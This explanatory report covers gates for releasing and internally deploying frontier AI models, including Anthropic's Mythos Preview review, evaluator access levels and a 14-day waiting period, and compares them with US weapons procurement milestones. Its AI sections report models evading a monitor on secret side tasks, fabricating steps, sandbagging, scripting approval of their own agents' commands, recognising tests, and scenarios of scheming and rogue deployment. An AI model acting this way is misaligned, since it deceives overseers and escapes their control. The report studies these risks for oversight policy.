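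The model refused to steal anything, even under pressure. But it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without alerting a monitor, and it sometimes invented steps it had not taken or submitted proofs it had identified as wrong. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation before Anthropic lifted the block.

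This was almost a complete gate, with a trigger, evidence, people to decide and a default that kept the model locked. In its account, Anthropic mentions no result that would have stopped the model, so the gate seems to have lacked a standard.

Anthropic later acknowledged that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which it found only when it monitored the model in internal use. The company says the 24-hour limit encouraged the team to focus on blatant failures, and the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of work that employees would give the model. It adds that the automated auditor struggled to simulate very long tasks, where Anthropic most expected trouble.

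Rare behaviour is a problem for any short test. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each response, independently of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n responses is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of its responses, evaluators need about 3/p responses to have a 95% chance of catching the behavior at least once. Anthropic's monitoring found that Mythos Preview tried to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, so evaluators would need at least 30,000 responses to have that chance of catching an attempt. In one case, an earlier version of the model started a second agent and wrote a script that imitated a keypress to approve that agent's commands.

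Anthropic's standard automated audit consists of 2,300 sessions. If each session gave the model one opportunity to misbehave, the audit would have about a one-in-five chance of catching a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 opportunities. The true odds are probably better, because the auditor deliberately tries to elicit misbehaviour and a session can contain dozens of conversations. The odds also depend on whether the auditor can create the conditions that trigger the behaviour.

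The company still considers the review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, with rehearsals on an earlier version and more tests inside the tools its staff use.

According to IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, nearly all the severe incidents happened with earlier internal versions, and Anthropic describes the final model as greatly improved. That is good news for customers of the final model, but much less reassuring about the gate before internal deployment, which is meant to protect the company from those earlier versions.

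### What outside evaluators would need

Outside evaluators usually work with less information than Anthropic's own team had. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before, so that developers and evaluators could describe tests more precisely.

| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
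|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question it, including versions without refusals, and read its chain of thought | Its instructions and tools, its safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tune it and see the probability it gives each possible next word | How the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter its internal calculations | Full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

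Even at the lowest level, the recommended testing window is 20 business days, a figure taken from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, some outside testers get no time before release, some get less than a week, and others get a few weeks. METR's access to GPT-5 began 20 weekdays before launch, but its evaluation lasted only three weeks. Charnock and colleagues knew of no developer that had given outsiders more than 20 business days.

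They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL2 for significant jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a much larger jump, or a case where the decision to deploy depends on the results. By that last criterion, any outside test that actually gated deployment would call for AL3. When they wrote, nobody had yet tried AL3 on a closed model.

Deeper access to a model can partly make up for a short test. An evaluator who can see that the model gives a dangerous answer a 3% probability doesn't have to ask the question hundreds of times to estimate that probability. But evaluators need time to use the extra access, and some hidden behaviours are very hard to find from outside, however long the test lasts. Letting outsiders inspect a model's internals also creates a risk of theft, which developers can reduce by keeping the weights on their own servers. The researchers consider AL2 feasible already.

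A drawback of long tests is that the model may change before the test ends. Evaluators could build and rehearse their tests on an early checkpoint, then rerun them on the final one. Anthropic drew much the same lesson from its 24-hour review. The developer would still have to leave the final version unchanged during the rerun.

### Can automation replace a long test?

OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated testing had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test intermediate checkpoints instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final model.

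OpenAI has since put a great deal of computation into the automated part of its testing. Before GPT-5.6, it spent more than 700,000 GPU-hours searching for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across a whole class of harmful requests. That amount of computation would take about 80 years on one chip or three days on 10,000. OpenAI also planned to continue the search throughout deployment. The case of Mythos Preview supports continued testing, since continuous monitoring found behaviour that a fixed test had missed. However, the model is already in use when testing during deployment finds a problem.

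GPT-5.5 is a harder case for the claim about near-final checkpoints. OpenAI (2026) released the model with what it called its strongest safeguards to date. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK institute had found a universal jailbreak for cyberattack requests after six hours of expert work. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version, according to The Decoder. OpenAI says its own outside testers confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. OpenAI may well be right, but the institute had results only for an earlier version of the safeguards, not the one customers got.

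A product can change even when the model's weights stay the same. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more computation in parallel. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tests Pro separately where it judges that the setting could affect the risk. This is a sensible way to save time if OpenAI can tell in advance where the setting will matter.

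According to MindStudio, Astra pursued unauthorised actions in 60 of 499 runs (12%) of simulated cybersecurity challenges in an earlier configuration and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) in a later one. A test of only the earlier configuration would have overstated the later one's rate thirtyfold. Evaluators would have had to test the later version to know that the rate had fallen.

More computation also can't solve the problem of a model recognising that it is being tested. jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, repeating the test will only measure that better behaviour more precisely.

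Checking whether a model mentions being tested is becoming a less informative way to tell whether it recognises a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so. METR, which tested the same model, observed substantial reasoning about the test environment.

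OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which covers Astra, shows the same difficulty with sandbagging. When researchers told Astra to secretly underperform, it could do so undetected. It also had more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write down anything incriminating. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. It still concludes that it needs ways to check models that don't depend on reading their chain of thought.

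A few more weeks of the same tests would do little about this. Evaluators need other kinds of evidence, such as the comparison Anthropic made when it suppressed Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested. That kind of comparison requires access to the model's internals. Evaluators also need to know how the developer trained the model. METR took some comfort from GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that training had taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators can't check this in an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems, which embedded evaluators might have.

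## Is a test before release too late to govern the next model?

A test before release is too late for some risks. By the time evaluators test a finished model for release, its weights may have existed for months, the developer's staff have often been using it, and it may have written some of the code that trains its successor. A release test can stop a company from giving customers a dangerous tool, but it does little about what happens inside the company before then and very little about the next model.

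### Harm that comes before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues that a powerful AI model is like a dangerous pathogen in a laboratory, which can harm outsiders before it is ever sold. Cars and toys, by contrast, are tested for crash safety and choking hazards before sale because most of the danger falls on the buyer.

Theft is the simplest case. An intruder can copy Heron's weights whether or not Heron is on sale. So a bad result in a release test may not make theft any harder, because the company postpones the launch but keeps the weights on the same servers with the same security.

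Internal use brings two more dangers. An employee might misuse the model, perhaps a version without the safeguards customers get, or the model might act on aims nobody gave it. METR's examples include an agent that sabotages research, copies its own weights off the company's hardware or persuades people to help it.

In early 2025 this was mostly a forecast, but METR has since looked at the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. This finding is about what the agents could have done, but staff were using these models, including some that no customer had seen.

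Suppose Heron has learned to hide failures in the code it writes, and the release tests reveal this in late July, when Osprey, the next model, is already in pretraining. The company can delay Heron's launch immediately, but it then has to work out which parts of Osprey's training code Heron wrote and whether Osprey has learned anything from faulty data.

Heron's fault here could have arisen by accident in training. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, worry most about a scheming model, one that covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company could use such a model for AI research, or even safety research, without realising that it was scheming, and the model could gain access and resources through that work. They present this as a scenario and concede that outsiders know very little about how companies use their models internally.

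They also raise the possibility that a company will never release a model if it is worth more as an in-house researcher than as a product. A release gate would then never apply to the company's strongest model.

### What earlier gates would require

METR considers a test before release necessary but insufficient, and would add checks at two earlier points. It says developers should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, at the latest. Before building a more powerful model, they should secure the weights they already have and forecast what the new model will be able to do, and they should avoid training one that their safeguards can't handle.

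The rule about weights is unusual because an auditor can gather the evidence without the new model, by trying to break into the servers that hold Heron while Osprey is still a plan. If the company can't protect Heron, it shouldn't yet have a more valuable model, and reaching that conclusion doesn't require predicting Osprey's abilities.

Stix and colleagues, writing for Apollo Research, focus on the period before internal use, when they want companies to test a highly advanced model for scheming and prepare a system card for cleared staff and government agencies. Staff would get different levels of access according to need. An Internal Deployment Team would do the technical monitoring, and a separate board would oversee decisions. Much of the proposal comes from rules for biological agents, new chemicals and new pesticides, under which regulators commonly restrict who may handle a substance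 before it reaches the market.

Much of this is feasible, since Anthropic held Mythos Preview for a 24-hour review before wider internal use. The review missed the most concerning behaviour, so even a well-timed decision gate can rely on too little evidence.

### The case for a regular schedule

Moving every test earlier also has a drawback. Developers are already in a hurry before a launch, and if the launch is waiting partly on a safety report, managers will press the safety team to finish on time, even if the report suffers. The researchers then drop other projects and spend a rushed week on work that they would need a month to do properly.

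Requiring tests before staff can use a model could make the rush worse. Engineers who expect a better research assistant want it immediately, and each day without access slows their other work. The rules also get more complicated, because a training run produces many checkpoints and staff may use several of them for different jobs. Companies will also resist disclosing anything about a model that their competitors don't yet know exists.

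A company could avoid some of the problems of tying safety tests to releases by publishing a safety report on all its current models every quarter, with no launch depending on it. The report could include unreleased models, such as any that are clearly more capable than the public ones and that staff have used for longer than a set time. To limit the burden, the rule could apply only above a certain level of capability, and the company could hold back sensitive details for a few months. A fixed schedule would also remove one reason for a company to keep its best models to itself, which arises if each release requires a lot of extra work.

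The argument is much stronger for disclosure than for gates. Regulators can still learn something they need to know from a report that arrives a month after engineers start using Heron, but a test finished that late has failed to delay that use. Testing on a fixed schedule also creates deadlines, as Anthropic found with its old three-month cycle.

A schedule also doesn't guarantee a good report. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers from such surveys.

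Testing on a schedule also depends on slow and continuous progress, a condition that a release gate can partly avoid. If evaluators test Heron in March and the company trains Osprey in April, the March results have to serve as evidence about Osprey until the June report. This is reasonable if Osprey is only somewhat better than Heron, and in ways that evaluators could foresee. The safeguards also need a buffer, so that they are good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training over the next several months, ideally six.

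### How much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress

Whether that condition still holds depends on how fast models are improving. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

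The researchers saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and records of training computation. They also held about fifteen interviews. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

The ratio of 1.9 could have been anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 with other reasonable choices in the analysis. It was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

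METR's overall judgement draws on all its evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes it at length: Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

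AI's contribution to this acceleration is less certain. METR found that interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI. METR thinks other causes probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

The staff's own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model estimated they were around 12 times as productive as normal. According to The Indian Express, that is double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. For example,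 an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

METR also warns that its main index could exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. But the estimate could soon be too low if AI takes over more research tasks.

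People still direct the work. METR heard that AI helps mainly as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his.

### Does one model's result still hold for the next?

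Suppose a company's safeguards have a buffer that would have lasted six months at the old pace. The table shows how long the buffer lasts at the speeds METR reports.

| Pace compared with before October 2025 | How long a six-month buffer lasts |
|---|---|
| 1.4 times (all developers' models included) | 4.3 months |
| 1.5 times (low end of METR's interval) | 4.0 months |
| 1.9 times (METR's central estimate) | 3.2 months |
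| 2.8 times (high end) | 2.1 months |

On the central estimate, the buffer just covers the shortest gap between Anthropic's Risk Reports, which is three months. It does not cover the longest gap, six months, at any of these speeds. The calculation rests on the assumption that danger grows in step with benchmark scores, which nobody has shown. A model might learn to break into a bank while gaining only two points, or gain ten points without learning anything useful to an attacker.

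Progress has not been especially smooth either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An evaluator who had extended the earlier trend would have underestimated these models.

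thezvi observes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when Mythos appeared and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. Neither version is comfortable for someone who wants to rely on last quarter's tests. If there was one jump, tests from just before it said little about the model just after it. If the pace has risen throughout, old results go out of date sooner.

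Evidence tied to a model's release can also lag behind unreleased models. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its system card for Haiku 5.5, and Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is a fair test of the calendar approach because an outside reviewer had unusual access. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the overall speed-up had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

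METR published its review of that report on 5 November, but its judgement of the models applies to 15 July, 113 days earlier. According to the review, those models had posed little catastrophic risk but might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. By the time the public could read this, at least two newer models had finished training.

So the buffer seems to have held in this case, but the warning came too late to affect what followed. More frequent reports would help, but only as far as evaluators can keep up with the measurements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

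At this pace, a quarterly report is useful for keeping outsiders informed, but it is a poor way to decide whether Heron may work on Osprey. That decision needs a trigger tied to Heron rather than to the calendar.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a rule of this kind. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes it as an experimental 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains each model that "advances the frontier". During this period, the company will not use the new model for research to improve the capabilities of future models. It can still use the new model for safety research and older models for capabilities research.

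Amodei wants a law that would make the wait much longer, between 60 and 90 days. A qualified agency could extend it, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of the plan. In the same account, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The wait would give people time to study a new model before it helped build the next one.

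The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own period over time, and that Amodei argues even a short delay stops a new model from starting on its successor at once. He announced the rule alongside a delay of at least six weeks to the pretraining of Anthropic's next model.

The voluntary rule has a clear trigger and a default that keeps the model out of capability research. But neither Lotz nor The Straits Times describes a test that the model must pass, so on the fifteenth day engineers could presumably use it for that research regardless of what the evaluators had found, or before they had finished. Fourteen days include ten working days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues recommend for outside evaluators. A sixty-day period would include about 43 working days, enough time to build a new test and repeat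 it if something went wrong.

The exemption for safety work makes sense, because researchers can hardly learn whether a model is safe without using it. But it will also cause arguments about work that improves both safety and capability. For example, an engineer might use the new model to find practice problems that the next model could cheat on. Removing those problems would make the next model more honest, and probably also a better programmer.

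The ban also doesn't cover the model's other jobs inside the company, unless another rule does. One advantage is that two weeks of ordinary, monitored work could reveal behaviour that a short review misses. But the wait doesn't prevent theft during that time, or harm the model causes in other jobs.

### How many rounds fit in a year

The purpose of a waiting period is easiest to see if AI research becomes fully automatic. Suppose a new model needs c days to produce a better one, and the better one must then wait w days before it can start on the next. Each round takes c + w days, so the largest number of rounds in a year is

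365 / (c + w)

With c = 5 and no wait, there is time for 73 rounds. A 14-day wait cuts this to 19, and a 60-day wait to 5.6. The next table adds a 90-day wait and two other values of c.

| Work per round | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 365 | 24.3 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| 45 days | 8.1 | 6.2 | 3.5 | 2.7 |

The 45-day row is closest to present conditions, because the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October came about one to two months apart. That spacing gives only a rough idea of the current pace, since the models may not have been three full generations and people directed the research.

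At that pace, a 14-day wait removes about a quarter of the rounds. If each round takes five days, the same wait removes almost three quarters. However fast research becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. The best argument for the rule is that it slows development little now but would slow it most if a runaway loop began.

Gains compound, so the number of rounds matters. If each round made a model 2% better on some measure, 73 rounds would multiply its score by 4.2 and 19 rounds by only 1.5.

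But the formula leaves out a good deal, most importantly that older models keep working during the wait. Suppose the new model could do the work for the next round in 45 days, and the older model works at four-fifths of that speed. During the 14-day wait, the older model does what the new one would have done in 11.2 days. The wait then delays the company by 2.8 days instead of 14, and it completes 7.6 rounds a year instead of 6.2.

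With a 60-day wait, the older model would finish the whole job in about 56 days, before the new one could begin. The company could keep producing models at a good pace, each with help from a model two or more generations back. The formula therefore limits how many times in a row a model can help build its immediate successor, not how many models a company can train in a year. That limit still matters if the main fear is a fault that passes from one model to the next faster than people can find it, but it slows overall progress less than the table suggests.

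The gain per round isn't fixed either. A company that has to wait can save up its ideas for one larger training run, so 19 rounds might achieve more than a quarter of what 73 would have. Evaluators would then face fewer but larger jumps between models, making it harder to use one model's results as evidence about the next.

A rule like Anthropic's would also require someone to decide which models advanced the frontier. Google, for example, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. The period also starts when training ends, but developers often keep training a model after they have begun to use it. If each update restarted the period, a model that kept improving might never become available for research, but if updates didn't count, a company could hold a modest version for 14 days and then improve it.

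### Objections to a waiting period

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects mainly to the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's summary, he argues that Amodei writes at length about keeping AI under control but not about controlling the officials who could shut it off. He also expects that regulating companies that can afford large legal teams will let them write the rules and keep newcomers out.

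The first complaint has some merit if an agency can extend the wait and the law sets no grounds for or limit on extensions. Lawmakers could answer much of it by requiring the agency to name the evidence it lacks and to decide by a set date. The second complaint seems weaker for this rule. A waiting period adds more delay than legal fees. The delay most hurts the developer with the fastest-improving frontier model, and that developer is unlikely to be a newcomer.

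Competition is a more serious difficulty. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With 45 days of work per round and a 60-day wait, a company would spend about 209 days of each year waiting. If it made no progress in that time, it could lose the smaller of those leads within a year. The real loss would be smaller, because older models would keep working during the wait. But the more those models achieve, the less the rule slows anyone down, so its supporters can't promise both a small competitive loss and a large slowdown.

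A law requiring every American developer to wait would remove the competitive problem among them, but not the one with China. A voluntary wait would leave both problems in place, which may be why Anthropic chose 14 days for itself while recommending at least four times as long for everyone.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls Anthropic's safety standard "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that good practice at a leading company will spread to its rivals, but thezvi replies that a company racing to stay in the lead also pushes its rivals to race. He supports testing and audits but thinks a company that does badly on them may face no consequences.

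That complaint applies to the waiting period too. If an evaluator finds on day 12 that the new model hides its mistakes, the rule as Lotz describes it gives her two more days. To keep the model locked after that, Anthropic would need a standard for what counts as a bad result and someone with the authority to extend the lock.

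## How do gates work in defence and other procurement?

American weapons law names an official for each decision, requires independent tests, and presumes that a programme will end if its costs overrun by enough. Anthropic's 14-day wait seems to lack much of this. The Department of Defense has worked under versions of these rules since the 1980s, with mixed results. Factories have built hundreds of weapons before the tests that were supposed to precede production, and few programmes have ended at a gate.

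### Milestones A, B and C

A large weapons programme needs three main approvals, then a fourth to build at full speed. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code gives the milestone decisions to a "milestone decision authority", the official with overall responsibility for the programme's acquisition decisions.

| Decision | What may begin | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone A | Work to mature the technology and reduce risk | An approved requirement, a plan for each known risk, a life-cycle cost estimate |
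| Milestone B | Engineering and manufacturing development | A preliminary design review, technology demonstrated in a relevant environment, cost and schedule estimates |
| Milestone C | Production, usually at a low rate | A stable design, results from development tests, a production plan |
| Full-rate decision | Production at the planned rate | Completed operational tests and an independent report on them |

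At Milestone B, the department commits to developing a particular system. It also decides how many units the contractor may build in low-rate initial production, a limited first run that supplies test units and gets the factory working. If that run exceeds 10% of the planned total, the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Defense to give Congress the reasons, but this rule does not forbid a larger run.

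The decision authority must send Congress a written record within 15 days of approving Milestone A or B. If something later undermines the basis for a Milestone B approval, the programme manager must report it immediately, and the authority may withdraw the approval.

Congress loosened the wording of Milestone B in December 2024. The older text, U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2016), required the authority to certify that the programme was highly likely to accomplish its mission and that its technology had worked in a relevant environment. Under the current U.S. Code, the authority confirms that fifteen factors "were considered".

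Suppose a new radar has worked only in a laboratory. Under the old wording, the official couldn't truthfully certify it. To approve the programme, she would have needed a national-security waiver, and the budget documents would have had to state prominently that the programme had not fully met the requirements. Now she can record that she considered the radar's immaturity and still approve the programme. She must still ensure that the information is "sufficient", but she judges whether it is. The amendment also removed a ban on delegating the certification.

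The old wording did not guarantee good decisions. The Sentinel missile passed Milestone B under that wording in 2020, and its costs exceeded the legal limit less than four years later.

### The test report before full-rate production

The most carefully protected evidence comes from operational testing, in which military users use the weapon under realistic conditions. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon official outside the programme, must approve the test plan in writing, including its funding. For major programmes, the Director also decides how many units the testers need.

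Under the U.S. Code, a manufacturer's employees can take part in an operational test only by doing jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance, and the company can't help set the criteria for judging the results. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or design documents doesn't count as an operational test.

The Director then reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive exactly the same text as the Secretary, and the department can't make a final decision to go beyond low-rate production until it does. A programme office therefore can't hide or soften a bad result before it reaches Congress.

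But the law requires a report without requiring it to be favourable, so the decision authority could approve full production even after the Director finds the weapon unsuitable for combat. In the terms used earlier for AI gates, this gate has a trigger, strong evidence, a decision-maker and a default, but no fixed standard for passing. Congress is the main check, because it can refuse funding after reading the report.

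The gate also limits only production. The department can put a weapon into operational use before the full-rate decision, but the law then requires the Director to report as soon as practicable afterwards.

### The F-35: more than 990 aircraft before the decision

In procurement, concurrency means producing a system while it is still being developed and tested. The standard example is the F-35, a stealth fighter that Lockheed Martin builds for the United States and its allies. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, 23 years after development began, according to the Congressional Research Service's *F-35 Lightning II* (2024).

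By then the programme had delivered more than 990 aircraft worldwide, according to Aviation Week's *F-35 Clears Long-Delayed Full-Rate Production Milestone*. The United States plans to buy 2,470, and 10% of that would be 247. The 990 include aircraft for other countries, so the comparison isn't exact, but production had gone well beyond a limited first run.

The War Zone's *F-35 Cleared For Full-Rate Production 17 Years After Its First Flight* reports that approval for full-rate production came more than four years behind plan. Rosenberg (2024), writing for the defence publisher Janes, puts the delay at nearly a decade against the initial projections. The last major operational test was a set of simulated battles against threats that a test range couldn't reproduce. The factory kept building F-35s while the simulator ran years late, and the pilots didn't finish the trials until September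 2023.

The approval changed little on the production line. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *At Last* called the new status "in some ways moot", since Lockheed was already building at close to capacity. The practical gain was that the programme could now negotiate multiyear contracts.

The F-35 went into production while it was still being tested, a practice called concurrency, so finished aircraft had to be reworked. In 2013, official estimates put the cost of reworking aircraft from the first ten production batches at about $1.7 billion. That is a small share of a programme costing hundreds of billions, and supporters of concurrency can fairly reply that the early jets trained pilots and that an idle factory also costs money. But the cost of fixing a fault rises with the number of aircraft delivered before testers find it. If a repair costs $2 million per aircraft, a fault costs $100 million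 to fix after 50 deliveries and almost $2 billion after 990. In 2012 Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, called the decision to start production years before the first test flight "acquisition malpractice".

The number of aircraft also limited what a refusal could achieve. The Marine Corps had declared its first F-35 squadron ready for combat in July 2015, and by 2024 the services and several allies depended on the aircraft. A refusal would have left those aircraft flying and the low-rate contracts in force.

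A smaller gate had more effect. In July 2023, the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s because an upgrade to their computers and software had not finished testing. Rosenberg notes that deliveries were still suspended on the day of the full-rate approval. Lockheed kept building jets and parked them. The Pentagon could refuse each new aircraft without giving up any it already had.

### The Nunn–McCurdy cost limits

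The Nunn–McCurdy law, which takes its name from two members of Congress in the early 1980s, sets limits on growth in the cost of each unit. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* defines the broader of its two measures as

program acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) / number of units

The other measure covers procurement alone. For both, the limits in U.S. Code's *Chapter 325* are the same.

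| Breach | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% or more | 30% or more |
| Critical | 25% or more | 50% or more |

Congress added a comparison with the original baseline in the defence act for fiscal 2006, because the Pentagon could otherwise avoid a breach by revising its baseline estimate. If a missile's baseline cost is $100 million, for example, the Pentagon might raise the baseline to $130 million before the cost reaches $155 million. The cost is then only 19% above the current baseline, but the breach is critical because the cost is 55% above the original one.

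A unit cost can also jump without any overspending. If development costs $10 billion and 100 aircraft cost $100 million each, the total is $20 billion, or $200 million per aircraft. If the department halves the order, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises to $300 million, a 50% increase. The law allows a programme to keep its milestone approval if the change in quantity caused the breach, provided the department didn't cut the order because of cost growth or delay.

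The programme manager reports unit costs every quarter, and must report immediately if there is reasonable cause to believe that they have passed the lower limit. If the service secretary confirms a breach, the secretary must notify Congress within 45 days of the immediate report or, for a quarterly report, of the quarter's end. After a significant breach, the department sends Congress a detailed report on the programme.

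After a critical breach, the Secretary of Defense must find the root cause and estimate the cost of finishing the programme, of modifying it, and of any reasonable alternative. The Secretary must then end the programme unless, within 60 days of the due date for the detailed report, he or she certifies to Congress that:

- continuing is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability at less cost;
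- the Pentagon's independent cost office finds the new estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its management can control the cost.

If the required report or certification is missing, the department can't commit money to the programme's major contracts. If the programme continues, the department must restructure it, and the Secretary must rescind its most recent milestone approval. The programme then needs a new approval before the department can sign or extend its contracts, although the milestone authority can allow contracts or extensions needed to avoid waste during the restructuring.

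This is a strong default, because a programme ends if nobody acts. But the comparison with alternatives favours the existing programme. Suppose a programme's estimated cost has risen from $10 billion to $16 billion, and the department has spent $8 billion, so finishing it would cost another $8 billion. An alternative that costs $9 billion from scratch would have saved $7 billion at the start, but it now costs $1 billion more than finishing the existing programme. The Secretary can truthfully certify that no cheaper alternative exists, even if nobody is reluctant to write off past spending.

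The F-35 also had a critical breach, in 2010. The Pentagon certified the program but rescinded its Milestone B approval, and didn't grant a new one until March 2012. Low-rate production continued in the meantime.

### Two breaches, two outcomes

The Sentinel missile is to replace the Minuteman III, the US land-based nuclear missile in service since 1970. In January 2024, the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel's unit cost had risen by at least 37% since its September 2020 baseline, from about $118 million to $162 million, which was already a critical breach.

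The Pentagon's review found even greater cost growth. On 8 July 2024, the Pentagon estimated that a modified programme would cost $140.9 billion, 81% more than the 2020 estimate of about $78 billion, and expected a delay of several years. It still certified Sentinel on all five grounds, judging the missile essential to national security and finding no cheaper alternative that would meet the military's needs. It also rescinded the Milestone B approval and ordered a restructuring of the programme.

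Most of the growth came from the launch sites and control centres, and from converting them from the older missile. Officials acknowledged that they had known too little about this part of the programme when they approved it in 2020. Testing the missile would not have exposed the problem. Before committing, the department needed a more mature design for the ground works, which the phase before Milestone B was meant to produce.

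The Army's Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter did end at this gate. In 2005, Bell Helicopter won the contract to replace the Army's ageing scout helicopters. By 2008, the estimated unit cost had risen 69%, from $8.56 million to $14.48 million, and the first deliveries had slipped from 2009 to 2013. The Pentagon declined to certify the programme in October 2008.

The helicopter's cost grew by a smaller percentage than Sentinel's, so the size of the overrun doesn't explain the different outcomes. Bell had built only a few prototypes, no unit depended on the new aircraft, and the Army could keep flying its old scout helicopters while it looked for something cheaper. The Pentagon accepted no substitute for Sentinel. The cost limit forced a decision in both cases, and the decision seems to have depended on whether an alternative was available.

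In one edition of its report, the Congressional Research Service counted 37 breaches since 2007. Few led to cancellation, but the law has had other effects. Programmes have had to restructure, and some managers have presumably controlled costs to avoid a breach, though that effect is hard to measure.

### Passing gates without the knowledge

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reviews the most expensive weapons every year. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), published in July, covers 104 programmes. The major programmes now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a usable capability, and GAO expects that to rise.

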